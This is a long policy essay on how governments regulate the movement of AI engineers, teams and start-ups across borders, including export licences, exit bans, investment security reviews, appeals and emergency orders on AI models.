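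Skill is the contested part because it is often what the new employer is paying for, and an engineer can't leave it behind. Forbidding someone to use it would effectively bar them from their field. The line between skill and know-how is also blurry. Someone who spent a year learning that a certain mix of training data fails will avoid it in the next job without telling anyone about it. One workable test is whether the engineer could write the knowledge down as instructions that a competent stranger could follow. Regulators can name that kind of knowledge on a control list, but a rule covering the rest would in effect restrict what work the engineer can do.

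### American licences for foreign staff

The US deemed export rule controls specific know-how when an employer shares it with foreign staff. The rule goes by the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, according to BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024), so an engineer born in China who later became Canadian counts as Canadian. BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs* say the rule regulates only the release of technology, not hiring. The reason they give for the rule is that people disclose design know-how most effectively by working side by side.

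The employer files a separate application for each person, with a passport, a visa, a career history that explains any gaps, and a plan for keeping the technology from unauthorised colleagues. BIS's policy is to approve the application if there is no unacceptable risk of diversion and the employer accepts the conditions. BIS took 62 days on average to process export licences of all kinds in 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*, so new staff may have to wait two months to start the work they were hired to do.

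The licence does little once an employee leaves. The employee certifies in writing that they won't pass on the technology without getting any authorisation they need, and the employer tells BIS once a year whether they still work there. If they have left, the employer gives the reason, if known, and BIS then ends the reporting requirement. An engineer who goes home after three years still has a legal duty to keep that commitment, but nobody checks whether they do.

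In 2014 Intevac, a Californian equipment maker, paid $115,000 to settle charges that included giving a Russian employee access to controlled technology without a licence. But the rule's largest weakness has been the gaps in its coverage. From October 2022, companies did not need a licence to release certain controlled technology for advanced computing and chip manufacturing to Chinese nationals in the United States. *Excluding Deemed Exports and Reexports from 15 C.F.R. § 742.6(a)(6)*, an October 2023 alert from the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General (OIG), reports that BIS relied partly on companies' internal processes instead. Commerce Department OIG (2024) later concluded that BIS had not minimised the risk of unauthorised releases to China.

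The same audit checked 76 of the 17,801 applications that BIS had approved for China over five years and found none that broke the regulations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. So BIS handled applications properly but had excused companies from filing many of the most relevant ones. American chip companies employ many Chinese engineers, and requiring a licence for each might have stalled whole design teams. Leading AI laboratories have the same problem, which became obvious in June 2026 when a government order barred Anthropic's foreign staff from two of the company's models.

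### American limits on citizens who work abroad

The October 2022 chip rules also restrict Americans. MeriTalk's summary of a GAO report mentions new licence requirements for Americans who develop advanced semiconductors. US citizens, permanent residents and companies need a licence to support the production of advanced chips at Chinese plants, for example by servicing equipment. An American engineer may need one to repair a Dutch machine that contains no American parts, because the rule depends on who does the work.

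This is about as close as American export law comes to controlling general skill. It is still fairly narrow, since it applies to particular kinds of plants and activities, and BIS has clarified that it doesn't cover clerical work. Within days of the rule, ASML, the Dutch maker of chip equipment, told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 Americans in senior posts at 16 listed Chinese chip companies, who had to leave their jobs, give up their citizenship or apply for a licence. Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese equipment maker AMEC, gave up his American citizenship and stayed at the company.

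Yin's choice shows the weakness of a limit based on nationality. It works on people who value their passport more than their job, but the government permanently loses authority over the others. The rule would also be much harder to apply to AI, because an American can advise a Chinese laboratory on training methods over a video link, whereas a chip plant is a large building whose output officials can roughly establish.

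### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea's Industrial Technology Protection Act of 2006 lets the government designate "national core technologies", mostly in industries such as chips, displays and batteries. A company needs approval to export a core technology it developed with public research money, and must report exports of other core technologies in advance. Workers can still change jobs, but leaking the technology is a crime. A separate law, in force since 2022, lets companies designate key specialists and sign contracts with them that limit moves to foreign competitors. Companies can also ask the government for information about these specialists' travel.

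Korean police reported 27 cases of overseas technology leaks in 2024, 20 of them involving China. In February 2025 a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for passing memory-chip technology to a Chinese manufacturer. But prosecutors have often failed. In 2021 Korean trial courts acquitted the defendants in 20 of the 33 cases they decided under the Act and imposed prison terms in only two. One difficulty was proving that a defendant intended the technology to be used abroad. The legislature has since changed the law so that prosecutors need only prove the defendant knew it would be, and has raised the maximum fine for leaking core technology overseas to 6.5 billion won, or about $4.5 million. The change in the standard of proof should produce more convictions, but it exposes engineers to prosecution for using a technique they honestly regarded as ordinary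 skill.

Taiwan restricts travel more directly. People who work on government-funded projects involving "national core key technologies" need permission to visit mainland China, and the requirement can last for three years after they leave the project. The fine for going without permission is NT$2 million to NT$10 million (up to about US$300,000). Because the restriction depends on public funding and a named project, people can know about it when they take the job. A 2022 amendment added prison terms of five to twelve years for obtaining these technologies illegally on behalf of China or another foreign power.

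Taiwan also penalises recruiters. Chinese companies can't do business there without permission, so secretly running a recruitment office is an offence even if every engineer it hires is free to leave. In March 2025 investigators said they were looking into 11 Chinese companies, including the chipmaker SMIC, after searching 34 places and questioning 90 people. They alleged that SMIC had used a Samoan company as a front. Pursuing the organiser is fairer than pursuing the engineer, who may not know who the real employer is. But it doesn't stop a company from interviewing people online from Shanghai.

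### China's travel limits

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that China's planning agency had summoned Manus co-founders Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about foreign investment rules and told them they couldn't leave the country, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). Both lived in Singapore. Fortune (2026) notes that Beijing routinely stops people it may investigate from leaving. The ban also gave officials considerable influence over a company that had moved beyond their reach.

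Two months later, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. The report relied on anonymous sources, and Reuters couldn't immediately verify it (Ghosh, 2026, *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*). In September Bloomberg reported that some executives' spouses and children now needed approval too, even for short trips. According to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026), the report cautioned that this isn't a blanket ban and that it's unclear whether every restricted person's family is affected.

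A regulation that took effect earlier that month, on 15 September, gave China a more specific legal power. The commerce ministry and other central departments can now stop a Chinese citizen from leaving if the person has violated export control or technology trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The same article limits other exit bans to between six months and three years but sets no limit for this one, according to Sinocism's English translation, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026). Officials must give the person written reasons unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation, an exception they could probably invoke in most AI cases.

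Lawyers disagree about how far the power extends. CISTEC (2026), a Japanese trade-control body, reads it as a clear legal basis for bans like the one on the Manus founders, even where nobody has broken a specific export rule. Song and Guan (2026), in *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841*, argue that officials need an actual violation and can't restrict someone solely because of their occupation or employer. The text better supports Song and Guan's reading, but this may not help engineers much, because an older law already lets central departments stop anyone from leaving if their departure may endanger national security or interests.

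Song and Guan also conclude that the regulation creates no general system of exit approval. If Bloomberg's reports are right, the approvals for AI staff rest on some other power, or on informal pressure that an engineer can't easily challenge. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reports that China's internet regulator has told the public the rules target people involved in illegal cross-border activity, not ordinary travellers. But Song and Guan advise companies to add foreign travel to their export compliance checks and to review employees who plan to join overseas competitors. Cautious employers may therefore vet conference trips that no official would have questioned.

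### Hiring a team without buying its company

In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of the three co-founders and most of the roughly 70 staff of Inflection, an American AI start-up, and paid a reported $650 million, mostly for a licence to its models. Microsoft bought no shares in the deal, and Inflection carried on with new management and a different business. Google made similar deals with Character.AI in 2024 and Windsurf in 2025, and Nvidia made one with the chip start-up Groq at the end of 2025.

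Such a deal gives the buyer nearly everything it wants from an acquisition. The licence lets the engineers keep using the methods and code they developed without being sued for taking trade secrets, and the fee lets the start-up repay its investors. But no shares change hands, so a review based only on changes in share ownership wouldn't cover the deal. The licence is also usually non-exclusive, meaning the start-up can license the same technology to others, and American merger rules generally don't treat such a licence as the purchase of an asset.

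Competition authorities have partly closed this gap. In September 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Inflection's team and know-how together were a business, so Microsoft's deal counted as a merger. It then cleared the deal. Germany's competition office also called the deal a merger but found that Inflection did too little business in Germany for a review. A security reviewer could apply the British reasoning. For example, a rule could treat a foreign company as buying a laboratory if it licenses the laboratory's core technology and hires more than half its technical staff within 12 months.

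Chinese law may already cover some of these deals. In *PRC’s First Overarching Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026), Freshfields interprets the outbound regulation's limits on posting and training staff abroad as applying even to deals without investment. Freshfields also thinks that licensing technology or seconding key staff can trigger the new outbound security review, but this is less certain because the review's text refers to investments and related assets. Neither provision clearly applies to engineers who resign and sign their own contracts, as they do in a licence-and-hire deal.

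### What scrutiny did to scientists

Researchers haven't yet measured the effects of China's travel limits, but several have studied American investigations of scientists with links to China. From 2018, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, investigated scientists, mostly over undisclosed foreign grants and posts. The journal Science reported in 2023 that the agency had examined 246 scientists, 103 of whom had lost their jobs. The Justice Department ran a parallel programme of prosecutions, the China Initiative, from 2018 to 2022.

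Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) used the publications of more than 113,000 American scientists from 2010 to 2021 to see whether the NIH investigations affected people whom nobody had accused. They compared scientists who had collaborated with colleagues in China to those who had collaborated with colleagues in other foreign countries. After 2018, the scientists with collaborators in China became less productive relative to the others, and the gap was larger when the researchers accounted for the papers' impact. The gap was also larger in fields with more NIH money and more Chinese collaboration, as one would expect if the investigations were responsible. The pandemic may explain part of the later decline, since China's borders stayed closed longer than most.

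For *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72% didn't feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had won federal grants, 45% said they now avoided applying. Frightened people may have been more likely to answer, so the true shares could be lower. The researchers also tracked departures through the addresses on published papers, using names to identify scientists of Chinese descent. About 900 left the United States in 2010 and 2,621 in 2021, and the share who went to China rose from 48% to 67%. Departures were already growing before 2018, but they grew faster afterwards.

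*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) looks at people earlier in their careers. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to attend an American doctoral programme, and those who attended became 4% less likely to stay after graduating. Many went to other English-speaking countries instead. The paper also estimates that hostility reduced the output of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States by 2% to 6%.

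None of this shows how much harmful transfer the investigations prevented. But a policy aimed at a few hundred people seems to have changed the behaviour of many thousands, and it pushed some of them towards the country officials were worried about. An exit ban, by contrast, can physically keep people in, but it could still deter those already abroad from coming home. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, found that of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. China would like some of them back, but they now have to consider whether they could leave again if they returned.

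### Whether a state has a claim on people it trained

Supporters of travel limits argue that the public paid for an engineer's education and often for their research, so the state should have a say when a foreign company benefits. 荣 reports that a research institute at Fudan University in Shanghai criticised Manus's move as "bath-style" overseas expansion, meaning the company washed off its Chinese origin before the sale. Many people would share this sense of unfairness, because a country that trains engineers for others to hire is subsidising its competitors.

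This argument would apply to a very large number of people. MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Of the top-tier researchers, 47% had taken their first degree in China, but only 28% worked there. For the United States, the figures were 18% and 42%. If undergraduate training gave a state a lasting claim, China would have one over more than a third of the top-tier researchers at American institutions, slightly more than the United States would.

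The cost of someone's training is a limited sum, so it is a better reason to require repayment than to stop them from leaving. The China Scholarship Council requires the students it sends abroad to come back for two years or repay the money with a penalty, and they know this when they accept. In the 1970s the economist Jagdish Bhagwati proposed taxing skilled emigrants' foreign earnings for the benefit of the countries they had left. But charges can also be abusive. In 1972 the Soviet Union demanded that emigrants repay the cost of their degrees. Few could afford it, and the charge mainly trapped Jewish citizens who wanted to leave. The Soviet Union stopped enforcing it the next year under pressure from the US Congress.

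The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, protects everyone's freedom to leave any country, including their own. States may restrict this freedom by law when necessary for reasons such as national security. The committee that monitors the treaty said in 1999 that holding state secrets isn't a sufficient reason to stop someone from leaving. China has signed the treaty but not ratified it, so the treaty doesn't fully bind China.

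National security is a better argument for exit limits than the cost of training engineers. Officials can't supervise what an engineer says after moving to a rival country, so if the engineer knows how to build a model that can break into power grids, an exit limit may be the only thing that works. This is a serious argument for restricting a few people with rare knowledge. Governments already impose conditions on staff in nuclear weapons programmes, who accept them when they take the job. But the security argument doesn't justify restricting an industry's leading engineers because they are good at their work, let alone restricting their children.

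Broad limits can also defeat their own purpose. According to InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, Bloomberg concluded in a September report that China's policy may make ambitious specialists choose between staying and leaving early in their careers. Someone who leaves at 23 takes less knowledge abroad, but the country loses the work they would have done at home.

### Narrower rules for moving teams

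The narrowest rule would apply only when people take code or weights with them. Officials can check this from download logs and returned laptops, and honest engineers can be sure they are complying. An employer that objects can mostly rely on trade secret law, so a government rule is useful mainly when the employer has agreed to the transfer, as when a whole company relocates. The rule would not cover a team that remembers its methods and rewrites the code in three months.

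A minimum team size would cover that case. A group that has worked together can divide up a large training run from its first day, while a lone engineer has to persuade new colleagues to change how they work. But people also leave for the same popular employer by coincidence. If a laboratory loses an average of six engineers a year to one foreign company, each deciding independently, the Poisson distribution gives the chance that departures in a given year will reach the threshold by accident. A foreign company that wants 20 of the laboratory's engineers can also stay below the threshold by spreading out its hiring.

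| Engineers hired within 12 months that trigger a review | Chance of a false alarm in a year | Time needed to hire 20 without triggering it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 71% | 4 years |
| 10 | 8% | 2 years |
| 15 | 0.1% | 1 year |

A threshold of about ten seems reasonable for a laboratory of this size, because two years is long enough for much of the know-how to go out of date. A small laboratory would need a lower number or a share of its technical staff. When Manus moved, its core group of about 40 was a third of the mainland team, so almost any version of the threshold would have covered the move. The hiring company should have to file, since engineers may not know who else is leaving. If it has no office in the country, officials could later refuse it permission to invest or recruit there. The old employer could also report a group departure, though it has a motive to exaggerate.

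Any delay imposed on a team should have a fixed end. China's labour law limits agreements not to join a competitor to two years and requires the employer to pay the worker during that time. A government that delays engineers for security reasons should give them at least the same protections. Paying ten engineers who earn $1 million a year their full salaries for six months would cost $5 million. A government could afford that for a truly sensitive team, and the expense would discourage officials from using the power routinely. The restriction should apply to starting the new job, not to leaving the country, because a holiday or a conference rarely transfers much capability.

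Founders need slightly different treatment because they are also owners. Officials can use the investment and export rules to review the shares and code that a founder puts into a foreign company, without stopping the founder from travelling. A founder who moves abroad with ten engineers would count towards the team threshold like anyone else.

Everyone else should have a safe harbour. An engineer who changes jobs individually, returns all files and devices, and doesn't join an organisation on a published list should need no permission and face no travel limits. They would still have to keep trade secrets and any listed know-how confidential. Employers could give departing staff a short written list of the controlled techniques they worked on, so that they don't have to guess what the law covers.

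This safe harbour would let an exceptional engineer take a laboratory's best ideas to a rival, which would sometimes do real damage. A government could make an exception for a small number of posts, such as those with access to the full training method of an unreleased leading model, if it tells people about the restriction before they accept the job and pays them for any delay when they leave. Extending the exception to all talented people would again give young engineers a reason to leave before they became valuable enough to restrict, which is the problem the safe harbour is meant to solve.

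## Setting deadlines, advance rulings, reasons and appeals

Suppose a start-up that makes AI software for inspecting power lines has agreed to sell itself to a foreign company for $100 million. It has $6 million in the bank and spends $1 million a month, so it can wait at most six months for the government's decision. Officials approve most such sales. The founders mainly need to know how long the review will take, whether anyone can tell them the likely result before they sign, and whether an approval will last.

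### One sale under three systems

If the start-up is American, the parties file a notice with CFIUS that describes the deal, the buyer's owners, the start-up's products and any government customers. The filing fee for a sale of this size would be $75,000. Most parties send a draft first. In 2025, CFIUS took about five working days on average to comment on a draft and another three to accept the final version. The committee then has 45 calendar days for a review and can add a 45-day investigation. It can take 15 more days in extraordinary circumstances, and if it refers the deal to the President, he has 15 days to decide. These periods add up to a maximum of 120 days.

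The hardest cases can take much longer, because the parties can withdraw a notice and file it again, which restarts the clock. Most who did this in 2025 had just learned that the committee saw a security risk, and they wanted more time to consider the committee's conditions. Clifford Chance's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) reports that parties withdrew and refiled 25% of notices, up from 18% in 2023. A company that refiles on day 90 and whose case then goes all the way to the President waits seven months.

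The clock also stops when Congress fails to fund the government. This happened three times between October 2025 and April 2026, for more than 120 days in total. A notice that CFIUS accepted on 1 December 2025 would have reached its 90-day limit around 19 May 2026, five and a half months later. The committee's published averages leave out these days, so they understate how long companies waited.

If the start-up is British and works in one of the 17 sensitive sectors, the buyer must file an online form and may not complete the purchase until ministers clear it. The Investment Security Unit first checks that the form is complete, which took an average of 11 working days in the year to March 2026, according to Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026). Ministers then have 30 working days to clear the deal or call it in for detailed review, and the median call-in for a mandatory filing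 came on day 29. A detailed review lasts 30 working days, plus another 45 if ministers need them, according to White & Case's *UK FDI*, and the parties can agree to a further extension.

The British review clock stops whenever officials formally request information. For deals that ended in an order, the median time from filing to decision was 122 working days, although only 99 counted towards the legal limits. A month has about 21 working days, so 122 is almost six months. The law firm Paul Weiss' *UK National Security and Investment Act 2025-26 Annual Report Published* converts about 110 working days to three and a half to four months, but the correct figure is slightly more than five.

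If the start-up is Chinese, the parties submit a form, their investment plan and a statement on whether the investment affects national security. Zhou describes three stages of 15, 30 and 60 working days, 105 in total. This matches the 2021 measures, though under them officials use the first 15 days to decide whether to review the deal at all, so the review itself accounts for only 90. Officials can extend the last stage in special circumstances, with no stated maximum. Time spent supplying extra documents doesn't count, and the count restarts if the parties change their plan. The order on Manus came 109 calendar days after MOFCOM announced that it was assessing the deal, which would fit within these limits, but officials never disclosed when they had started counting.

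| Route | Approximate time to a decision | Cash left from six months' supply |
|---|---|---|
| US short form, cleared | 5 weeks | Almost 5 months |
| US full notice, 90 days | 3.5 months | 2.5 months |
| US full notice, every extension and the President | 4.5 months | 1.5 months |
| US notice refiled on day 90, then the same route | Over 7 months | None |
| UK, cleared without a call-in | 2 months | 4 months |
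| UK, called in and ending in an order (median) | 5.8 months | Less than a week |
| China, all three stages without a pause | 5 months | 1 month |

These times include the average wait for officials to accept an American or British filing, but not the weeks lawyers spend preparing it. A start-up with one month of cash is already in serious trouble, because finding another buyer or investor usually takes several months and the sale agreement probably forbids looking for one during the review. The buyer knows this and can demand a lower price in the fifth month. A rule could reduce this pressure by letting the buyer lend the start-up enough to cover its normal spending during the review, provided the buyer gets no shares, board seat or technical information in return.

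Most companies won't face the longest routes.

| | United States, 2025 | Britain, year to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Filings | 207 full notices and 140 short forms | 1,324 |
| Cleared at the first stage | 67% | 96% |
| Detailed reviews | 114 | 60 |
| Allowed with conditions | 15 | 8 |
| Blocked | 2 | 1 |
| Abandoned during review | 10 | 4 |

The American figures count a refiled deal twice, and the 67% figure covers both short forms and notices. The British figure for abandoned deals comes from Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report*. China publishes no comparable figures, so a founder in Shanghai can't estimate the chance of a long review.

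British filings rose by 16% in a year, from 1,143 to 1,324, but the average time officials took to accept a mandatory filing rose by more than half, from 7 working days to 11. Waiting times often grow faster than arrivals. In the simplest mathematical model, the average time in a queue is proportional to 1/(capacity − arrivals). If the unit could handle 1,500 filings a year, the increase would cut its spare capacity from 357 to 176 and roughly double the wait. A government can therefore speed up its reviews considerably by no longer requiring a few hundred harmless filings. According to Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom Government Publishes the Fifth Annual Report* (2026), ministers plan to exempt some internal reorganisations and to concentrate the AI category on companies that develop or modify advanced AI.

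A deadline also needs a consequence for missing it. Under European merger rules, a deal counts as approved if the Commission doesn't decide in time. Security officials would dislike automatic approval, and some would ask parties to withdraw and refile, as happens in Washington. A rule could allow one refiling and cap the total review time at, for example, six months, including all pauses except those the company causes by answering late. Officials would occasionally have to decide on incomplete evidence, and they would probably block some deals that they would have cleared with another month of work.

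### Advance rulings and short forms

The founders would save the most time if they could learn before signing whether they had to file. An advance ruling is a binding official answer to that question. In the COINS Act, Congress told the Treasury to create something similar for Americans who invest in Chinese technology companies. Covington's *FY26 NDAA Outbound Investment Provisions Overview* (2025) says the Treasury could publish some opinions without naming the parties and keep others confidential. The Treasury would also publish a list of companies it considers covered, but the list won't be complete, so a fund can't assume that an unlisted company isn't covered.

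The current rule offers no such procedure, and the new regulations aren't due until March 2027. The opinions won't be true advance rulings, because Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025) describes the feedback as non-binding. In *US Treasury's 'Reverse CFIUS' Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026), Skadden expects them to be narrow. Congress authorised up to $150 million for the programme, but the Treasury requested less than $10 million, with seven new staff. If those seven did nothing else and spent five days on each question, they could answer about 300 a year. That is plenty for a programme that receives about 60 notifications a year, but it might not be enough if the Treasury bans investment in every Chinese AI developer and each fund asks whether its target counts as one.

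An advance opinion is much more useful to companies if it binds the government. The three BIS opinions on cloud software didn't stop the Commerce Department from restricting foreigners' use of two Claude models. The American tax authority has a better system. It gives a taxpayer a written ruling for a fee of tens of thousands of dollars, and normally honours the ruling if the taxpayer's account of the facts was accurate. It also publishes the ruling without names.

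A binding advance ruling on AI would need an expiry date, since a model can change within months. Issuing rulings would also take staff away from reviews, and some companies would submit several versions of a deal to find out how much the government would allow. A fee and a limit of one question per deal would discourage this. The government could waive the fee for small companies, which have the most to gain from an early answer.

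Short forms can save time. An American company can file a declaration, a brief version of the notice, and get a response within 30 days. In 2025, CFIUS cleared 92 of 140 declarations, asked the parties to file a full notice in 36 cases, and reached no conclusion in 11. Full notices took roughly 66 days on average, excluding pauses. If a company has to start again with a full notice when its declaration fails, a declaration with a chance p of clearance takes 30 + (1 − p) × 66 days on average. This is below 66 when p is above about 45%. The 2025 clearance rate was about 66%, so the average declaration saves time, but a company that thinks its own chance is below 45% should file a full notice from the start.

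The United States is also testing a faster route for investors it already knows. Hughes Hubbard's *CFIUS Seeks Public Input on Proposed Known Investor Program* explains that frequent investors would give the Treasury information about themselves in advance, so that officials wouldn't have to collect it again for each deal. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026), the proposed criteria concern an investor's record with CFIUS and its ties to adversary countries, and don't formally limit the program to investors from a list of friendly nations. Sidley's *US Treasury Publishes Its Proposal for a Fast-Track CFIUS Known Investor Program* (February 2026) found it unclear whether the benefits would justify a potentially burdensome application.

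A scheme that gives investors trusted status would mostly help large funds that buy American companies every year. It would do little for a start-up whose only serious buyer has never invested in the United States. Because the scheme vets the investor and not the technology, officials should still examine a trusted fund's purchase of a laboratory with unreleased model weights. A fund should lose its trusted status if its ownership changes.

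### Closed deals, transition periods and compensation

An approval is worth more if the government can't revisit it. Once CFIUS clears a deal, the government can reopen it only if the parties misled the committee or seriously broke its conditions. If the parties never filed, CFIUS's power to review the deal never expires, as HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) warns. In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Chinese company Suirui to sell Jupiter Systems, a Californian maker of video walls that Suirui had bought in 2020. CFIUS pursues few unfiled deals. In 2025, it identified thousands of potential ones, opened inquiries into 62 and requested filings for nine. But a later buyer of the start-up has to allow for a review indefinitely.

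In Britain, ministers have five years from completion to call in a deal outside the mandatory categories, but only six months once they know about it. The parties can therefore shorten the uncertainty to six months by telling officials about the deal. This seems the better rule, because it rewards disclosure and still lets the government investigate deals that companies concealed. By Baker McKenzie's count, ministers called in six unfiled deals in the latest year, and three ended in orders. The drawback of a fixed limit is that a harmless purchase can become dangerous in year six if the company develops something new. The government could deal with that through export controls on the new technology.

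When rules change, companies also need to know which version applies to deals they have already signed. The US Treasury's proposal would add dates to its existing outbound regulations so that they continue to govern investments made while they were in force. A new requirement could similarly exempt contracts signed before the government announced it, as long as the parties finish within 90 days. Companies might use those 90 days to hurry sensitive technology abroad, so a government could exclude unreleased weights and training methods from the grace period and keep it for customers and suppliers who depend on an existing service.

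Few governments promise to compensate companies harmed by a review. The UK government's *National Security and Investment Act 2021 Annual Report 2024-25* has a section on the financial help ministers can give a company affected by a final order, but no company is entitled to it. Full compensation for blocked deals would be a mistake, because parties could agree on an inflated price for a sale they expected the government to stop. Compensation for official delay is easier to defend. If a government reviewed 200 companies a year, missed its deadline by two months for four of them and covered their spending of $1 million a month each during the delay, it would pay $8 million. This is small compared with the value of the deals, and it would give the finance ministry a reason to complain about slow reviews.

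The same reasoning supports limits on unwinding orders. If the parties filed and the government let its deadline pass, it should not be able to make them reverse the sale later. If they didn't file, the government needs that power, but returning everything to the sellers may be the worst way to use it. The Chambers lawyer contrasts the Manus order with the US treatment of TikTok, whose American business went into a new joint venture in January 2026, with ByteDance keeping less than 20%. A sale to an acceptable new owner can remove the foreign control that worries officials without making engineers separate systems and data they have already merged. But a sale may take longer, and the original buyer has to sell when everyone knows it has no choice.

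Officials can also make unwinding easier by acting early. CFIUS imposed interim measures on two deals filed in 2025 while it was still reviewing them. If an AI company has already been sold, an interim order could forbid the buyer to copy weights, move staff or merge customer data until the review ends. If the government wants to be able to unwind a sale, it should have to issue this order within a few weeks of learning about the sale.

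### Reasons and appeals

In March 2012, Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon near a US Navy training site without asking CFIUS beforehand. That September, President Obama ordered Ralls to sell them, without showing the company any of the evidence against it. The statute bars courts from reviewing the President's findings, but in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court held that the government had taken the company's property without due process. The court ruled that Ralls was entitled to notice of the action, access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it.

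The government argued that Ralls had been free to submit whatever it liked to the committee. The court answered that a company can't rebut concerns it doesn't know about. This is the best practical argument for giving reasons, and it applies strongly to AI. If officials think a start-up's software can take control of a power grid when it can only read photographs of power lines, the company's engineers could correct the mistake in an afternoon, but only if they know about it.

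*Ralls* gave companies only limited protection. They still have no right to see classified evidence, which may be most of the file in a case about AI and foreign intelligence. The court also relied on the fact that Ralls already owned the property, so a buyer that waits for approval before completing its purchase may have a weaker claim than one that completes it first. The court didn't decide whether wind farms near the site were dangerous. Ralls and the government settled in 2015, three years after the order.

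In Britain, a company can ask the High Court for judicial review, usually within 28 days. The judge decides whether ministers acted lawfully, fairly and rationally, but doesn't redo the security assessment. In December 2022, ministers ordered LetterOne, an investment company with Russian founders, to sell Upp, a regional broadband provider. LetterOne challenged the order, but the court rejected its case in November 2024 and gave ministers wide latitude on national security. The judgment came almost two years after the order, and a start-up with six months of cash would have gone bankrupt long before then.

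A Chinese company or its buyer can't bring such a case, because Article 35 of the Foreign Investment Law makes security review decisions final, ruling out both administrative appeals and lawsuits. The Chambers lawyer argues that the parties can make their case earlier, by consulting officials before filing, answering questions, changing their plan or accepting conditions, and that a prohibition probably means these talks failed. That may be true of most cases, but outsiders can't tell whether it was true of Manus, because the decision was a single sentence. Early talks also work poorly if officials don't have to disclose their concerns.

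Governments have good reasons to keep parts of a review secret. An explanation could expose an informant or show a rival which technologies officials can't yet defend against. A foreign intelligence service could also propose a series of small purchases to see which ones the government stops. Secrecy helps companies too, since a start-up could lose customers who learned that its sale was under investigation. CFIUS must keep filings confidential. The British government has no duty to publish anything about an individual deal before a final order, according to its *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022).

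These arguments justify withholding sources and technical details, but not withholding every reason. Officials can usually say whether they object to the buyer, the technology, the data or the location without revealing how they know. Britain publishes a short notice of each final order, but Dechert notes that the government's annual report doesn't explain individual decisions, so companies have to infer what they can from its statistics. Buyers with Chinese links accounted for 2% of accepted filings and 30% of call-ins, though the law applies to buyers of every nationality, including British ones.

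Reasons for approvals would help companies even more than reasons for refusals, because there are far more approvals and they show what is safe. A government could publish a paragraph on selected approvals a year after each decision, without names. In a small industry, readers would sometimes guess the company, so the parties should be able to ask officials to remove identifying details.

Appeals need to be faster and fairer. A panel of security-cleared judges and technical experts could see the secret evidence and decide within 30 days whether it supports the order. British courts already use special advocates, cleared lawyers who argue for a party in closed hearings but can't tell the client what they heard. Britain made nine final orders in the latest year, so even if every company appealed, the panel would have fewer than one case a month. Officials who expected an appeal might write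 more cautiously, but they might also drop weak cases, which would be a benefit.

An appeal doesn't protect companies from changes in politics. President Biden blocked Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel in January 2025, and President Trump let it proceed with conditions five months later, after a new review. When the stated reason is only a general risk to national security, no one can tell which facts, if any, changed between the two decisions.

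### Emergency orders

Ordinary deadlines are too slow if someone is about to send a dangerous model's weights abroad, so a government needs the power to act first and explain later. But if officials can use that power whenever they like, following the published rules doesn't protect companies. Anthropic had 90 minutes' notice of the June 2026 order on its two Claude models. According to CEPA, a think tank, the American and British governments had both reviewed the public model, Fable 5, before its release. Those reviews didn't give the company the kind of safe harbour that follows a CFIUS clearance.

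In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) proposes a new agency that would conduct a 72-hour review of an urgent threat before issuing a temporary order. Independent experts would then check the finding, and the agency would have to publish or deliver a written determination within 30 days. An order would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines, and a court could review it. The agency could also choose a milder remedy, such as requiring a patch for a narrow bypass, or limiting access to some users if the danger were greater.

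The 72 hours are the most debatable part. Fable 5 had been public for three days when the order came, so a review of that length would have doubled the time attackers had to use the bypass. That would have been a serious risk if the bypass let them break into power grids, but if it did little that weaker models couldn't, the review would have spared customers an 18-day shutdown. Rasser thinks three days are enough because the agency would test one specific claim against results it already had from examining the model before release. That may be true for models from the large American laboratories, but officials would have no such results for a model they hadn't examined. They would also need more people, since the existing US testing centre has about 30 staff.

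A better trigger would let officials act immediately to stop a transfer that nobody can reverse, such as a delivery of weights, because a delay of a few days usually does the parties little harm. Unless attacks have begun, officials should have to reproduce the danger and show that the ordinary procedure would be too slow before they stop a service that is already running. A named senior official should sign the order and be responsible for the judgement.

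The order needs an expiry date that officials can't extend indefinitely. American presidents have to renew national emergencies every year, but they have renewed the one President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 every year since. A limit of 30 days with one renewal would be stricter, and the renewal should require a new written finding. If the danger lasted longer, the government would have to use its ordinary powers or ask the legislature for new ones. This could leave a gap in the government's powers when the legislature is slow, but two months is long enough to draft a temporary rule.

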